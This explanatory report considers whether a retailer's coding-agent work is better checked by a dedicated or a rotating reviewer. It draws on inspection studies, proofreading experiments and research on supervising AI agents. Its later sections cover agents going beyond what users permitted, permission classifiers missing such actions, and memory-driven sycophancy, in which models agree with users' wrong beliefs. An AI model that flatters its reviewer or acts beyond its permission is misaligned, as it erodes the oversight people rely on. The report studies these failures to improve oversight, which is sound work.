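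Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate what would happen if the state assigned inspectors at random within each district, or made them all equally strict. Under random assignment, more than 80% of inspections would be the inspector's first visit to that restaurant.

| Simulated arrangement | Critical violations per inspection | Risk factors | Non-critical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignment | 1.62 | 2.54 | 3.75 |
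| Random assignment | 1.90 (+17.6%) | 2.92 (+14.8%) | 4.17 (+11.3%) |
| Everyone like the average inspector | 1.49 (−8.0%) | 2.53 (−0.6%) | 3.50 (−6.6%) |
| Everyone like the strictest inspector | 5.02 (+211%) | 8.81 (+246%) | 9.38 (+151%) |

Making inspectors uniform increases the number of reported violations only if the common standard is strict. Making everyone as strict as the strictest inspector would add 12 to 17 times as many violations as random assignment, so Jin and Lee conclude it would be the better choice if it cost less than 12 to 17 times as much. But it's doubtful that any training could do this, or that it should, since the strictest inspector may just be the fussiest.

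Random assignment might also work less well in practice than in the simulation. Inspectors would travel further and visit fewer restaurants unless the state hired more people. The estimates also come from a system in which restaurants usually had an inspector they knew. If owners expected a new inspector every time, they might keep the whole kitchen in better order, and reported violations could fall because the policy was working.

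### What carries over to an agent project

Jin and Lee had no independent check on which violations were real or serious, so some of the newcomers' extra reports may have been fussy. The gap was largest for critical violations, though, which is somewhat reassuring. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* found that inspectors in and around Seattle cite critical violations much more reliably than non-critical ones, although Florida and the Seattle area may define "critical" differently.

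Jin and Lee (2013) found, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, that Florida inspectors detected 11% more violations when they used new handheld devices that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Use of the devices was also associated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning linked to restaurants, so at least some of the additional violations probably mattered. The 11% increase is close to what a new inspector adds for non-critical violations. A retailer could likewise give its dedicated reviewer a list of areas to recheck, including code they approved long ago, before paying somebody new to learn the project.

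Florida's inspectors need almost no context about a particular restaurant, because the same 55 items apply in every one. Some of a code reviewer's work is similar, such as looking for passwords left in the code, missing tests or amounts that aren't in whole cents. A newcomer with a list could do those checks well on the first day. But in week 31 they couldn't have learned from any list that the checkout retries for three days, and a count of violations wouldn't show that they had missed it.

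A kitchen also changes little between visits, while an agent adds new code every week. The dedicated payments reviewer is seeing Friday's changes for the first time, so the drop after a first visit applies most directly to older code they have already approved, such as the refund routine. Later changes can build on an error in that code, so problems could accumulate during a long tenure even though they didn't in Florida's restaurants.

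The small estimate for targeted compliance is less reassuring for agent projects. A restaurant gets a form of ticked boxes about twice a year and has to guess from it what the inspector cares about. An agent that keeps its reviewer's weekly written comments could learn the reviewer's priorities much faster.

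## Repeat visits by medical-device and factory inspectors

Florida's records show that new inspectors report more violations, but not whether the extra violations would have made anyone ill. Inspections of medical-device plants can be checked against later recalls of faulty products. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years.

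### Recalls as an outside check

The number of violations recorded depends partly on how strict the investigator is. Recalls depend much less on that, because they happen later and concern the products themselves.

FDA investigators mostly examine how a plant controls its own work. Ball and colleagues reprint an anonymized finding in which a company had changed how it handled suppliers who refused audits, but hadn't opened the internal file that its own procedure required. An investigator needs judgement to see whether such a lapse could lead to a faulty device, so the work is more like code review than like checking a fridge's temperature.

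Recalls are an imperfect measure too. Companies can start them voluntarily, so one that recalls a faulty product promptly may look worse than one that knows of a fault but doesn't recall the product. Only 80 of the recalls were in Class I, the FDA's most serious category, so the results mainly concern less serious faults.

### What followed the second and third visits

The study sorts inspections by result: "no action", "voluntary action", where the FDA leaves the company to fix the problems, and "official action", the most serious. Ball and colleagues estimated that, across all visits, the hazard of a recall (the rate at which recalls occur) was 34% lower after "no action" and 24% lower after "voluntary action" than after "official action", so inspection results were a useful warning of recalls.

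Inspection results became less useful for predicting recalls when the same investigator came back. In a model of the full data, a "no action" result lowered the logarithm of the recall hazard by 0.31, and each further visit by the same person cancelled 0.16 of that. After about two more visits, plants that passed were no safer than plants that failed. In the journal publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Ball makes the stronger claim that results predict recalls only on an investigator's first visit to a plant. The model can't confirm such a sudden change because it assumes that every further visit has the same effect.

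Recalls also became more frequent with repeat visits, whatever the inspection's result. Compared with after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the hazard (the rate at which recalls occur) was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third.

The last figure is much less certain than the others. Investigators made 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits (under 4% of all inspections) and 114 later ones. Both percentages also come from an additional analysis the researchers did after their main one.

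Returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to record "official action", so a study of those verdicts alone would have found no decline. But the estimate is imprecise, and each additional visit could have lowered the odds of "official action" by as much as 18% or raised them by as much as 27%. If the verdicts really stayed the same, the increase in recalls is less likely to have come from returning investigators knowing where to look and forcing companies to act.

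Siemsen suggests that managers and a returning investigator become familiar with each other, which allows the plant to relax its standards. Less careful inspection, which Jin and Lee inferred in restaurants, would also lead to more recalls, and the device data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether troubled plants attract repeat visits

The FDA might send the same investigator back to plants it is worried about, and those plants would have more recalls no matter who inspected them. In the raw data, investigators tended to have made more visits to plants with more recalls in the previous three years, although the correlation was weak (0.17).

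Ball and colleagues found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how often the same investigator had been there, after accounting for the company, its products and other factors. But investigators had about a third more experience with plants whose devices needed the FDA's premarket approval, which the agency generally requires for the riskiest products. The recall models adjust for the type of device, so this difference alone shouldn't produce the recall result.

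Follow-up visits could also bias the result, since an investigator who finds a serious problem may return to see whether the company has fixed it. When the researchers kept only routine surveillance inspections, each additional visit by the same investigator still raised the hazard by about 26%, slightly more than in the full data. The result also held when they compared inspections by the same investigator, so lenient investigators returning more often are unlikely to explain it.

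The models still have two gaps. They compare plants within the same company, whereas Jin and Lee compared each restaurant with itself. If a company has one bad plant and the FDA keeps sending the same person there, adjusting for the company won't remove the resulting bias. The models also don't adjust for the plant's total number of past inspections. An investigator can make a third visit only to a plant that has had at least three inspections, and the FDA may inspect risky plants more often. The FDA didn't assign investigators at random, so the 21% is best read as an association, though it held up under several good checks.

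### Never again, or never twice in a row

The researchers considered full rotation, in which an investigator never inspects the same plant twice, and alternation, in which an investigator never inspects the same plant twice in a row. Of the 1,570 repeat visits in the data, 73% directly followed a visit by the same investigator. Full rotation would have changed the investigator for all 1,570 visits, and alternation for at most 1,147.

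Each additional visit directly after the same investigator's last one raised the recall hazard by about 22%, while returning after someone else's inspection was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. This difference is some evidence that the increase did not arise simply because riskier plants were inspected more often. If it had, plants where an investigator returned after a gap should also have had more recalls, since they too must have had at least three inspections.

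The size of that improvement is hard to believe. The estimate is based on 423 visits, and in the most detailed model it varies from 24% after "voluntary action" to 72% after "official action", which suggests that each figure comes from few cases. A safer reading is that alternation seems to avoid the harm of immediate repeat visits and may do better than full rotation because the returning investigator still knows something about the plant.

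If two people alternated weeks on the payments service, the reviewer with the odd weeks would handle both the seven-day rule in week 9 and the week 31 proposal to delete the numbers sooner. If the agent had proposed the deletion in week 32 instead, it would have gone to the other reviewer, who hadn't approved the rule. The reviewer with the even weeks would approve the wrong exchange rate in week 6, but the other could question it in week 7 without reopening a decision of their own. The retailer would need both reviewers to learn the service and read each other's approvals.

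### The price of 100 fewer recalls

According to INFORMS, rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year across all device plants, or 20% of the total, for $800,000 in additional travel, which is $8,000 per recall avoided. If only a tenth of that reduction were real, the FDA would spend $80,000 per recall avoided, which may still be cheap compared with tracing and replacing devices that hospitals already use.

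The published 20% estimate looks high next to the study's other figures. Assume that all plants start with the same risk, and that the hazard is 21% higher after second visits and 57% higher after all later ones than after first visits. The actual mix of visits would then lead to about 109 recalls for every 100 that would occur if every visit were a first visit. Making every visit a first visit would therefore prevent 9 of those 109 recalls, or roughly 8%. The published estimate could still be right if repeat visits are concentrated at plants with many recalls, or if the risk keeps rising after the third visit.

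The estimate also assumes that repeat visits cause the additional recalls, and that newcomers will do as well when no investigator ever returns to the same plant. The FDA would also need enough qualified people to send. The estimate includes only travel costs. The sample had about 224 repeat visits a year, so $800,000 is at most $3,600 per visit, which would pay for a trip but leave little for additional days spent learning the plant. A software project has no travel costs, and most of the expense is the time a new reviewer spends learning the project.

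### Factory audits with a returning team member

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) covers 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety, with an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

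In 15% of the audits, at least one team member had audited the factory before. These teams reported about 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5) when the factory's circumstances and the team's other characteristics were held constant. The table compares this with other differences between audits.

| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
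| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| The longest-serving auditor had six years' service instead of two | +0.6 |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | +0.1 |
| It was the factory's second audit instead of its first | −0.9 |

The last row shows why the number of earlier inspections matters. Factories improve after audits, whoever does them, and a team can include a returning member only if the factory has had an audit before. Short and colleagues adjusted for this, since returning auditors would otherwise have looked much worse, and compared each factory with itself. Managers at the auditing company told the researchers that they chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so there is less reason to suspect that troubled factories got the same people back.

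Even so, the 4% is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 8% fewer violations. When the researchers left out each factory's first audit, which could never count as a repeat visit, the estimate fell to about 3% and could have been chance. The same happened when they kept only teams of two or more. They call their results robust because the estimates stayed similar in size, but the results show at most a small decline.

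It is smaller than in Florida, possibly because auditors usually worked in teams, so a returning auditor often had a colleague who was new to the factory. For the payments service, this is an argument for adding a second reviewer rather than replacing the first.

The count also weights all violations equally, so a locked emergency exit counts the same as a fault in the toilets. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified it, and locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them. A 4% drop in the count doesn't show whether returning auditors miss serious violations such as locked exits or only trivial ones.

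In *Monitoring the Monitors*, an earlier summary of their work, Short and colleagues say the result supports rotating auditors to stop long-term clients from capturing them. But they acknowledge in the journal version that they could not observe why returning auditors reported less. Who paid for the audit had twice as large an effect as whether the auditor was returning, and a new auditor would still work for the same customer.

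### Skill in reviewing and familiarity with one site

The factory data distinguish general experience from familiarity with one site. Audits reported more violations when the team's longest-serving auditor had spent more years at the auditing company, but the increase levelled off after about six years. Training in auditing was also associated with more reported violations, and the increase for two additional courses was about as large as the decrease for having a returning team member. The results for training and returning members weakened in the same smaller samples, but the result for years of service held up in all of them. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

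The device data show a similar contrast. In the model that compared investigators with themselves, each additional inspection at other plants lowered the recall hazard by roughly 1%, while each additional visit to the same plant raised it by about 21%. Experience at other plants had almost no effect in most of the other models, so it seems harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as originally adopted, requires the independent bodies that certify device makers to include someone on each audit team who has assessed similar technology before. These bodies must also limit familiarity by rotating team members, and a lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Audits happen at least once a year, so a lead auditor can still make three consecutive visits, which in the American data is already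 enough for recalls to become more frequent.

A retailer can likewise look for a reviewer who has checked payment systems at several companies and train that person in how agents fail, whether or not it rotates its reviewers. Familiarity still has some value. Several factory-audit managers told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back could save time because the auditor already knew the site and its staff.

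The inspection studies probably understate how much such knowledge helps in code review. Device plants averaged about two inspections in seven years, so a returning investigator may have remembered little about the plant beyond having inspected it before. The payments reviewer, by contrast, comes back every Friday and learns more each time.

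## Proofreading experiments on familiar text and one's own text

Inspectors who return to a plant may notice less, but they may also have become friendly with its managers, or their agency may have sent them back for a reason. Psychologists can rule out both in a laboratory, where they decide who reads which text. They also plant the errors, so they know how many there are. They can compare someone new to a text, someone who has read it before and someone who wrote it, a distinction the field studies can't easily make.

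### Rereading helps people find new errors

The first experiments found that people proofread a text better once they knew it, contrary to what an advocate of rotation might expect. In *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy, 1983), some people read a correct copy of a short passage several times before they proofread a copy with misspellings, such as "ahout" for "about". Others saw only the faulty copy. The people who knew the passage found about 10% more of the errors and worked faster, according to *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a dissertation that reviews this research and adds two experiments.

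A reader who already understands a passage may have more attention left for the letters, or may have stopped reading for meaning and just be scanning for odd-looking words. Levy and Begin (1984) tested this and concluded that readers familiar with a text still took in both the print and the meaning, only more efficiently. In *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986), Levy, Newell and colleagues found that familiarity also helped people catch real words planted in the wrong places, such as "sail" for "sale", which someone scanning for odd spellings would miss.

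Repetition didn't reduce people's attention either. In six experiments reported in *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same text four or five times and cross out the misspellings, which were different each time. The readers got faster and still found at least as many misspellings as before. This is close to a direct test of whether attention diminishes with repetition. Florida's restaurant inspectors, by contrast, reported fewer violations from their second visit onwards. This may be because a new misspelling could turn up anywhere, so the readers had less reason than an inspector to skip a part that had been clean before.

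Levy's readers sped up without missing more errors, which also makes the audit partners' hours harder to interpret. Lead partners spent about 15% less time on a client in their fifth year than in their third, which could reflect carelessness or greater efficiency.

Levy's original design favours familiar readers, though. They learned the passage from a correct copy, so every planted error contradicted something they already knew. The payments reviewer in week 31 is in the same position if they remember why the service keeps its reference numbers for seven days. But the refund routine was already wrong when the reviewer first read it, so they learned the wrong version. Because the misspellings in *Fluent Rereading* changed at every reading, those experiments can't show whether people would have kept missing the same one.

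### Errors in one's own essay

Familiarity with a text may affect proofreading differently when the proofreader wrote it. In a 1993 experiment by Daneman and Stainton, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, one group proofread their own essays and another proofread essays by other students that they had never seen. A third group proofread another student's essay after reading a correct copy of it three times. The experimenters had added errors to all the essays and told the students so.

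Burgoyne reports that the writers found 20% fewer errors than students who had read someone else's essay three times, and that those students found 7% more than students who had not seen the essay before. If these are percentage points, as similar figures in the dissertation are, the writers did about 13 points worse than the students new to the essay.

Daneman and Stainton argue that writers miss errors because they remember an essay so well that they hardly read it. An occasional word reminds them of what comes next, and they fill in the rest from memory. According to Burgoyne's summary, Pilotti and Chodorow (2012), in *Does familiarity with text breed complacency or vigilance?*, suggest that people may do this automatically and without meaning to. If so, telling a reviewer to be careful won't help much. The students in the 1993 experiment knew there were errors to find, and the writers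 still missed more of them.

Burgoyne could not reproduce the result. In a first experiment with 63 students, those who proofread their own essays found slightly more errors than those who proofread somebody else's. Burgoyne suspected that the writers didn't know their essays well enough for memory to interfere with their proofreading, so in a second experiment half of the 100 students studied the essay before proofreading it. Each essay contained 20 planted errors, some misspellings and some real words in the wrong place. A camera tracked the students' eye movements, including fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

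| Essay | All errors found | Wrong words found | Misspellings found | Time spent | Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 85.4% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 181 seconds | 809 |
| Own, studied first | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 163 seconds | 707 |
| Someone else's | 85.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 183 seconds | 805 |
| Someone else's, studied first | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 197 seconds | 857 |

The results fit what Daneman and Stainton would have predicted. Students who had studied an essay proofread it better if it was someone else's and worse if it was their own. But the gap between the two groups that studied is six points, or about one error in 20, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Writers who had not studied did as well as strangers. The eye movements give clearer support. Writers who had studied their essays spent 17% less time on them than students who had studied someone else's, and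 rested their eyes on fewer spots, as people would if they were filling in words from memory.

Pooling the comparisons from both experiments, Burgoyne estimated that writers were 0.11 standard deviations worse on their own text, with a 95% interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Based on the spread of scores in the second experiment, that is roughly one percentage point worse, with an interval from six points worse to four points better. The 13-point disadvantage found in 1993 is well outside this interval. Burgoyne calculated that a reliable test of an average effect this small would need about 4,300 people. The 1993 samples were smaller than Burgoyne's, so the true disadvantage, if there is one, is probably much smaller than 13 points, at least for people who have written something and not gone over it again.

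*Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* gives a further reason for doubt. Its 36 participants each wrote an essay, then searched for a particular letter in it and in a stranger's essay. They missed the letter less often in their own essay. Writers can evidently attend to the letters in a text they know well when the task requires it. However, searching for a letter is easier than proofreading in one respect, because the searcher doesn't have to notice an error.

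The choice of proofreader may matter more than who wrote the text. In Burgoyne's first experiment, students who scored higher on problem-solving tests tended to find a larger share of the errors, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45 depending on the test. A retailer might therefore gain more by choosing a good reviewer than by worrying about whether they have become too familiar with the code.

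### Slips and wrong beliefs

Software already catches many misspellings, whether in an essay or in code, so the results for wrong words are more relevant here. Across all four groups in Burgoyne's second experiment, students found 83% of the wrong words and 88% of the misspellings. They also found fewer of the errors in small grammatical words such as "of" and "and" (82%) than in words such as "school" (91%), perhaps only because the small words are shorter. Studying someone else's essay raised the share of wrong words found by about six points but did not change the share of misspellings found. This difference, too, could just about be chance, but it fits the 1986 result and makes sense, because readers can spot a wrong word by comparing it with the intended meaning.

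In all of these experiments on people's own essays, someone other than the writer introduced the errors. In *Error detection/correction in collaborative writing*, Pilotti and Chodorow used a computer program to insert them and treated the task as a model of several people working on one document. Burgoyne compares the task to checking a manuscript after an editor has made unwelcome changes. The writer's own idea of the text is correct, and the error departs from it.

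Burgoyne had a good reason for not using the students' own mistakes. If a student who doesn't know the difference between "affect" and "effect" left such an error in, nobody could tell whether they had overlooked it or didn't consider it an error. But excluding those mistakes leaves out the errors that authors are least able to find. A writer who types "form" for "from" will recognise the slip once they see it, while one who believes that "effect" is right won't notice the error however carefully they reread. The experiments compare how well people find slips, so they probably understate how much an author benefits from another reader.

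The reviewer of a payments service also has to find a kind of error that these experiments hardly cover. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, distinguish spelling and similar errors from contextual ones, which a reader can find only by remembering earlier parts of the text and putting them together. The clash between week 9 and week 31 is a contextual error spread over 22 weeks. For difficult texts, Mouthaan and Vitello tentatively suggest precautions such as using several proofreaders, allowing more time and sending shorter sections, but they stress that all their suggestions need testing. Shorter sections might help a code reviewer find slips, but could make it even harder to see that a change conflicts with something in another part of the service.

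The laboratory conditions also made it unusually easy to stay alert. Burgoyne's students spent about three minutes on an essay with 20 errors, or one every nine seconds, and they knew that somebody had planted them. A code reviewer may go through a whole Friday's changes without encountering a serious fault. Nobody in these experiments had to keep looking for months while finding little, so the good results for repeated reading are weak evidence about attention in week 40.

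### When the reviewer has steered the agent

These results suggest that being familiar with a text and having written it can affect proofreading differently. People who had only read a text generally found more errors in it, while people who had written it found fewer in one study and about as many in another. Daneman and Stainton attributed the writers' difficulty to extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself. On their view, someone who had read a text often enough would eventually have the same difficulty. The readers in *Fluent Rereading* had not reached that point after five readings. Nobody knows whether or when a person who reviews code every week for a year would reach it.

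A reviewer who only reads the agent's changes and approves or rejects them is most like the familiar reader, for whom the experimental results are mildly encouraging. Many reviewers do more, since the GitHub records show them instructing agents and correcting the code themselves. After 30 weeks of this, the payments reviewer has specified the refund routine, corrected it twice and approved the result. That makes them part author, though not quite as the students were, because the agent chose the wording. The reviewer knows by heart what they asked for but is unlikely to know the code that well, so they still have to read it to see what it does.

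Knowing the intention well should help a reviewer notice slips, such as the agent accidentally converting a refund twice, because the result departs from what they asked for. It doesn't help them catch a wrong instruction. If they gave the agent the wrong exchange rate, the code will match what they asked for.

The retailer could have the reviewer write down each instruction, and have someone from finance check the refund instructions against the promises made to customers. That person would need little context because they would not have to read any code. This check would not catch places where the agent failed to follow a correct instruction, but the dedicated reviewer is best placed to find those errors.

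### Taking a break instead of leaving

In their second experiment, Daneman and Stainton waited two weeks before giving students the essays to proofread. The writers then found as many errors in their own essays as other students found in a familiar essay by someone else. A break may therefore give some of the benefit of replacing a reviewer while keeping the reviewer's knowledge of the project. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small experiment. Burgoyne's writers did as well as strangers even on the day they wrote their essays, so they had no disadvantage for a break to remove. Daneman and Stainton tested only intervals of 20 minutes and two weeks, so their results don't show whether a weekend would be enough.

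A dedicated reviewer who looks at the payments service every Friday gets two weeks away from it only on holiday. If a second person took every fifth review, the dedicated reviewer would get a two-week gap each time. If two people alternated weeks, each would have a two-week gap before every review. Alternation also looked better than consecutive visits in the medical-device data, though the gaps there usually lasted much longer than two weeks and another person had looked at the plant in between.

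The retailer can also give a reviewer a break from one piece of code while keeping them on the project. For example, the reviewer could approve the refund routine in week 6, leave it alone, and reread it in week 10 as if it were new. The only extra work is the rereading. Over those four weeks the reviewer may usefully forget how the routine works, but they may also forget why it was written that way, so they should write down the reasons before putting it aside.

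However, a break won't correct a wrong belief. In week 10, the reviewer who approved the routine will still think that refunds use the exchange rate on the day of the refund. They would be more likely to see the mistake if they reread the code beside the retailer's published refund terms instead of beside their own instruction.

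## How experienced users and their AI agents adapt to each other

The essays in the proofreading experiments stayed the same regardless of who read them, but an agent can adapt its work to its reviewer, and the reviewer can adapt their checking to the agent. Either adaptation can save hours, but it can also let faults through.

### What changes after hundreds of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as they gain experience. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could turn this off to let the agent work unattended, and they could interrupt it at any time.

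The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

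These users may have become careless after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, so they have stopped watching and step in only when something has visibly gone wrong. Or they may have learned which few steps matter, so they watch for those and no longer approve the trivial ones. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation and takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The interruptions are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may do more work in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, as a reviewer might. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.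 People who dislike an agent rarely reach 750 sessions with it, so the trend may partly reflect which users kept using the agent.

A better study would follow the same users over time and count the faults they missed. If experienced users were choosing better where to pay attention, they would tend to interrupt before a harmful step and would miss no more faults than before on tasks of similar difficulty. If they were just less careful, they would mostly interrupt after a visible failure and would miss more of the faults that produce no error message.

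The study measures experience with the tool, not time on one project, and someone could spread 750 sessions over 30 codebases. A rotating reviewer who joins the payments service in week 30 may already have a long-standing habit of letting the agent run, in which case rotation won't remove the habit.

### Approval by reflex

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

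Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who no longer approves individual steps on code he writes himself but still checks by hand when the work affects other teams. This is how an experienced user would focus review where it matters more, although the example comes from a vendor's customer story.

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

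The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not harm their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier decides which actions to block, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants in the group that relied on human approval refused about 60% of the agent's requests to do something beyond its task (they approved 96 of 238). The level of attention depends on the set-up. The fall within a session is more relevant to long projects, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others.

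Reports of real accidents also suggest that the volume of requests is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear, so the user had little chance of answering properly. Because these are all reports of accidents, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

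Agents request permission while they are working, whereas the payments reviewer judges finished changes on Friday. The reviewer could approve every command automatically and still read the resulting code carefully. The decline in Anthropic's experiment also happened within one session, and the experiment doesn't show that the testers would have started the next session at 5%. The decline therefore supports splitting a long Friday batch in two more than it supports replacing the reviewer.

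### Checking work that is usually right

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to code review. In the study, 36 programmers each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a fault that the checks missed. All the programmers were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

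The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single good result may therefore be enough to undo the effect of a warning. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and some of the tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that, though a sample this small could still mislead.

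Feedback may have a longer-lasting effect. After the first round, the programmers saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The payments service could similarly tell the reviewer about every fault later found in work they had approved, which would take little effort and wouldn't require a change of reviewer.

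Skill in Python made a detectable difference to how many silent faults people resolved, but experience with agents did not. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A retailer still has reason to choose its reviewer for programming skill, and to be wary of treating hundreds of hours with an agent as a qualification.

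The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A dedicated reviewer who has come to like the agent, and who must write a long explanation to reject a change, has both reasons to approve it.

These experiments don't show what happens over months. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers completed six tasks, and half of the agent's solutions to the tasks containing faults failed visibly. A reviewer on a good project may see a serious fault only once a month. In an interview before the experiment, one person said of everyday AI use, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

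### How an agent comes to fit one reviewer

An agent can adapt to its reviewer without anyone retraining the underlying model. On the payments service, it could happen like this:

1. Over ten weeks, the reviewer asks 30 times for shorter functions and more tests, and never mentions exchange rates.
2. The agent, or a memory program attached to it, saves a brief note: keep functions short and test each new one.
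3. At the start of the next task, the software adds this note to the text that the model receives, along with any instruction file the team has written.
4. The model writes code that follows the note, so the reviewer has fewer objections and approves sooner.
5. The approvals enter the record too, and the agent may treat them as evidence that the reviewer is satisfied with everything else.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that an agent shouldn't infer a preference from repeated approval, because the approval may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. Anthropic's classifier has made a similar mistake. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had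 said or approved earlier as permission.

Approvals can also influence an agent through training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If a company then counts those approvals as successes when it trains the next model, that model will produce more summaries and plans of this kind, which makes careful checking even harder. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. One retailer's reviewer would also contribute very little to such training, so rotating reviewers inside one company could hardly prevent the loop.

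### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Researchers have measured this effect, which they call sycophancy, in conversation but not in code review. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which readers of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

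The models answered without any context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile that a program had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
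| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the user. Telling an agent to follow the reviewer's preferences may therefore make it adapt more than the stored comments alone would.

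In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked at what memory systems keep. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and later asked the model a question the belief would lead it to get wrong. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

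On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it received the whole conversation and 18% to 41% of the time with memory systems. On science and medical questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with memory systems. These percentages don't apply to a coding agent, because GPT-5.2 is several generations old and the questions all had a right answer that the model already knew.

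The likely cause does seem relevant to code. Bensal and colleagues found that the systems mainly saved short extracts of what the user said and often dropped the surrounding correction. Suppose the payments reviewer writes that refunds should use the day's exchange rate, and the agent replies that the published terms promise the rate on the day of purchase. If the memory program saves only the reviewer's sentence, the objection is gone by the following Friday. When users explicitly admitted their mistake, one system's rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. A reviewer who changes their mind should therefore say so in writing, and somebody should check that the agent's notes have changed too.

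### When fitting the reviewer becomes a fault

An agent that learns from feedback is doing what the reviewer wants. If a good reviewer asks for tests, the agent should write them next time without being reminded. If the team deleted all the agent's notes on feedback, reviewers would have to repeat the same comments every week. Bensal and colleagues' results support keeping such notes. When the user's stored belief was correct, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the model's initially wrong moral answers and around 40% of its initially wrong science answers.

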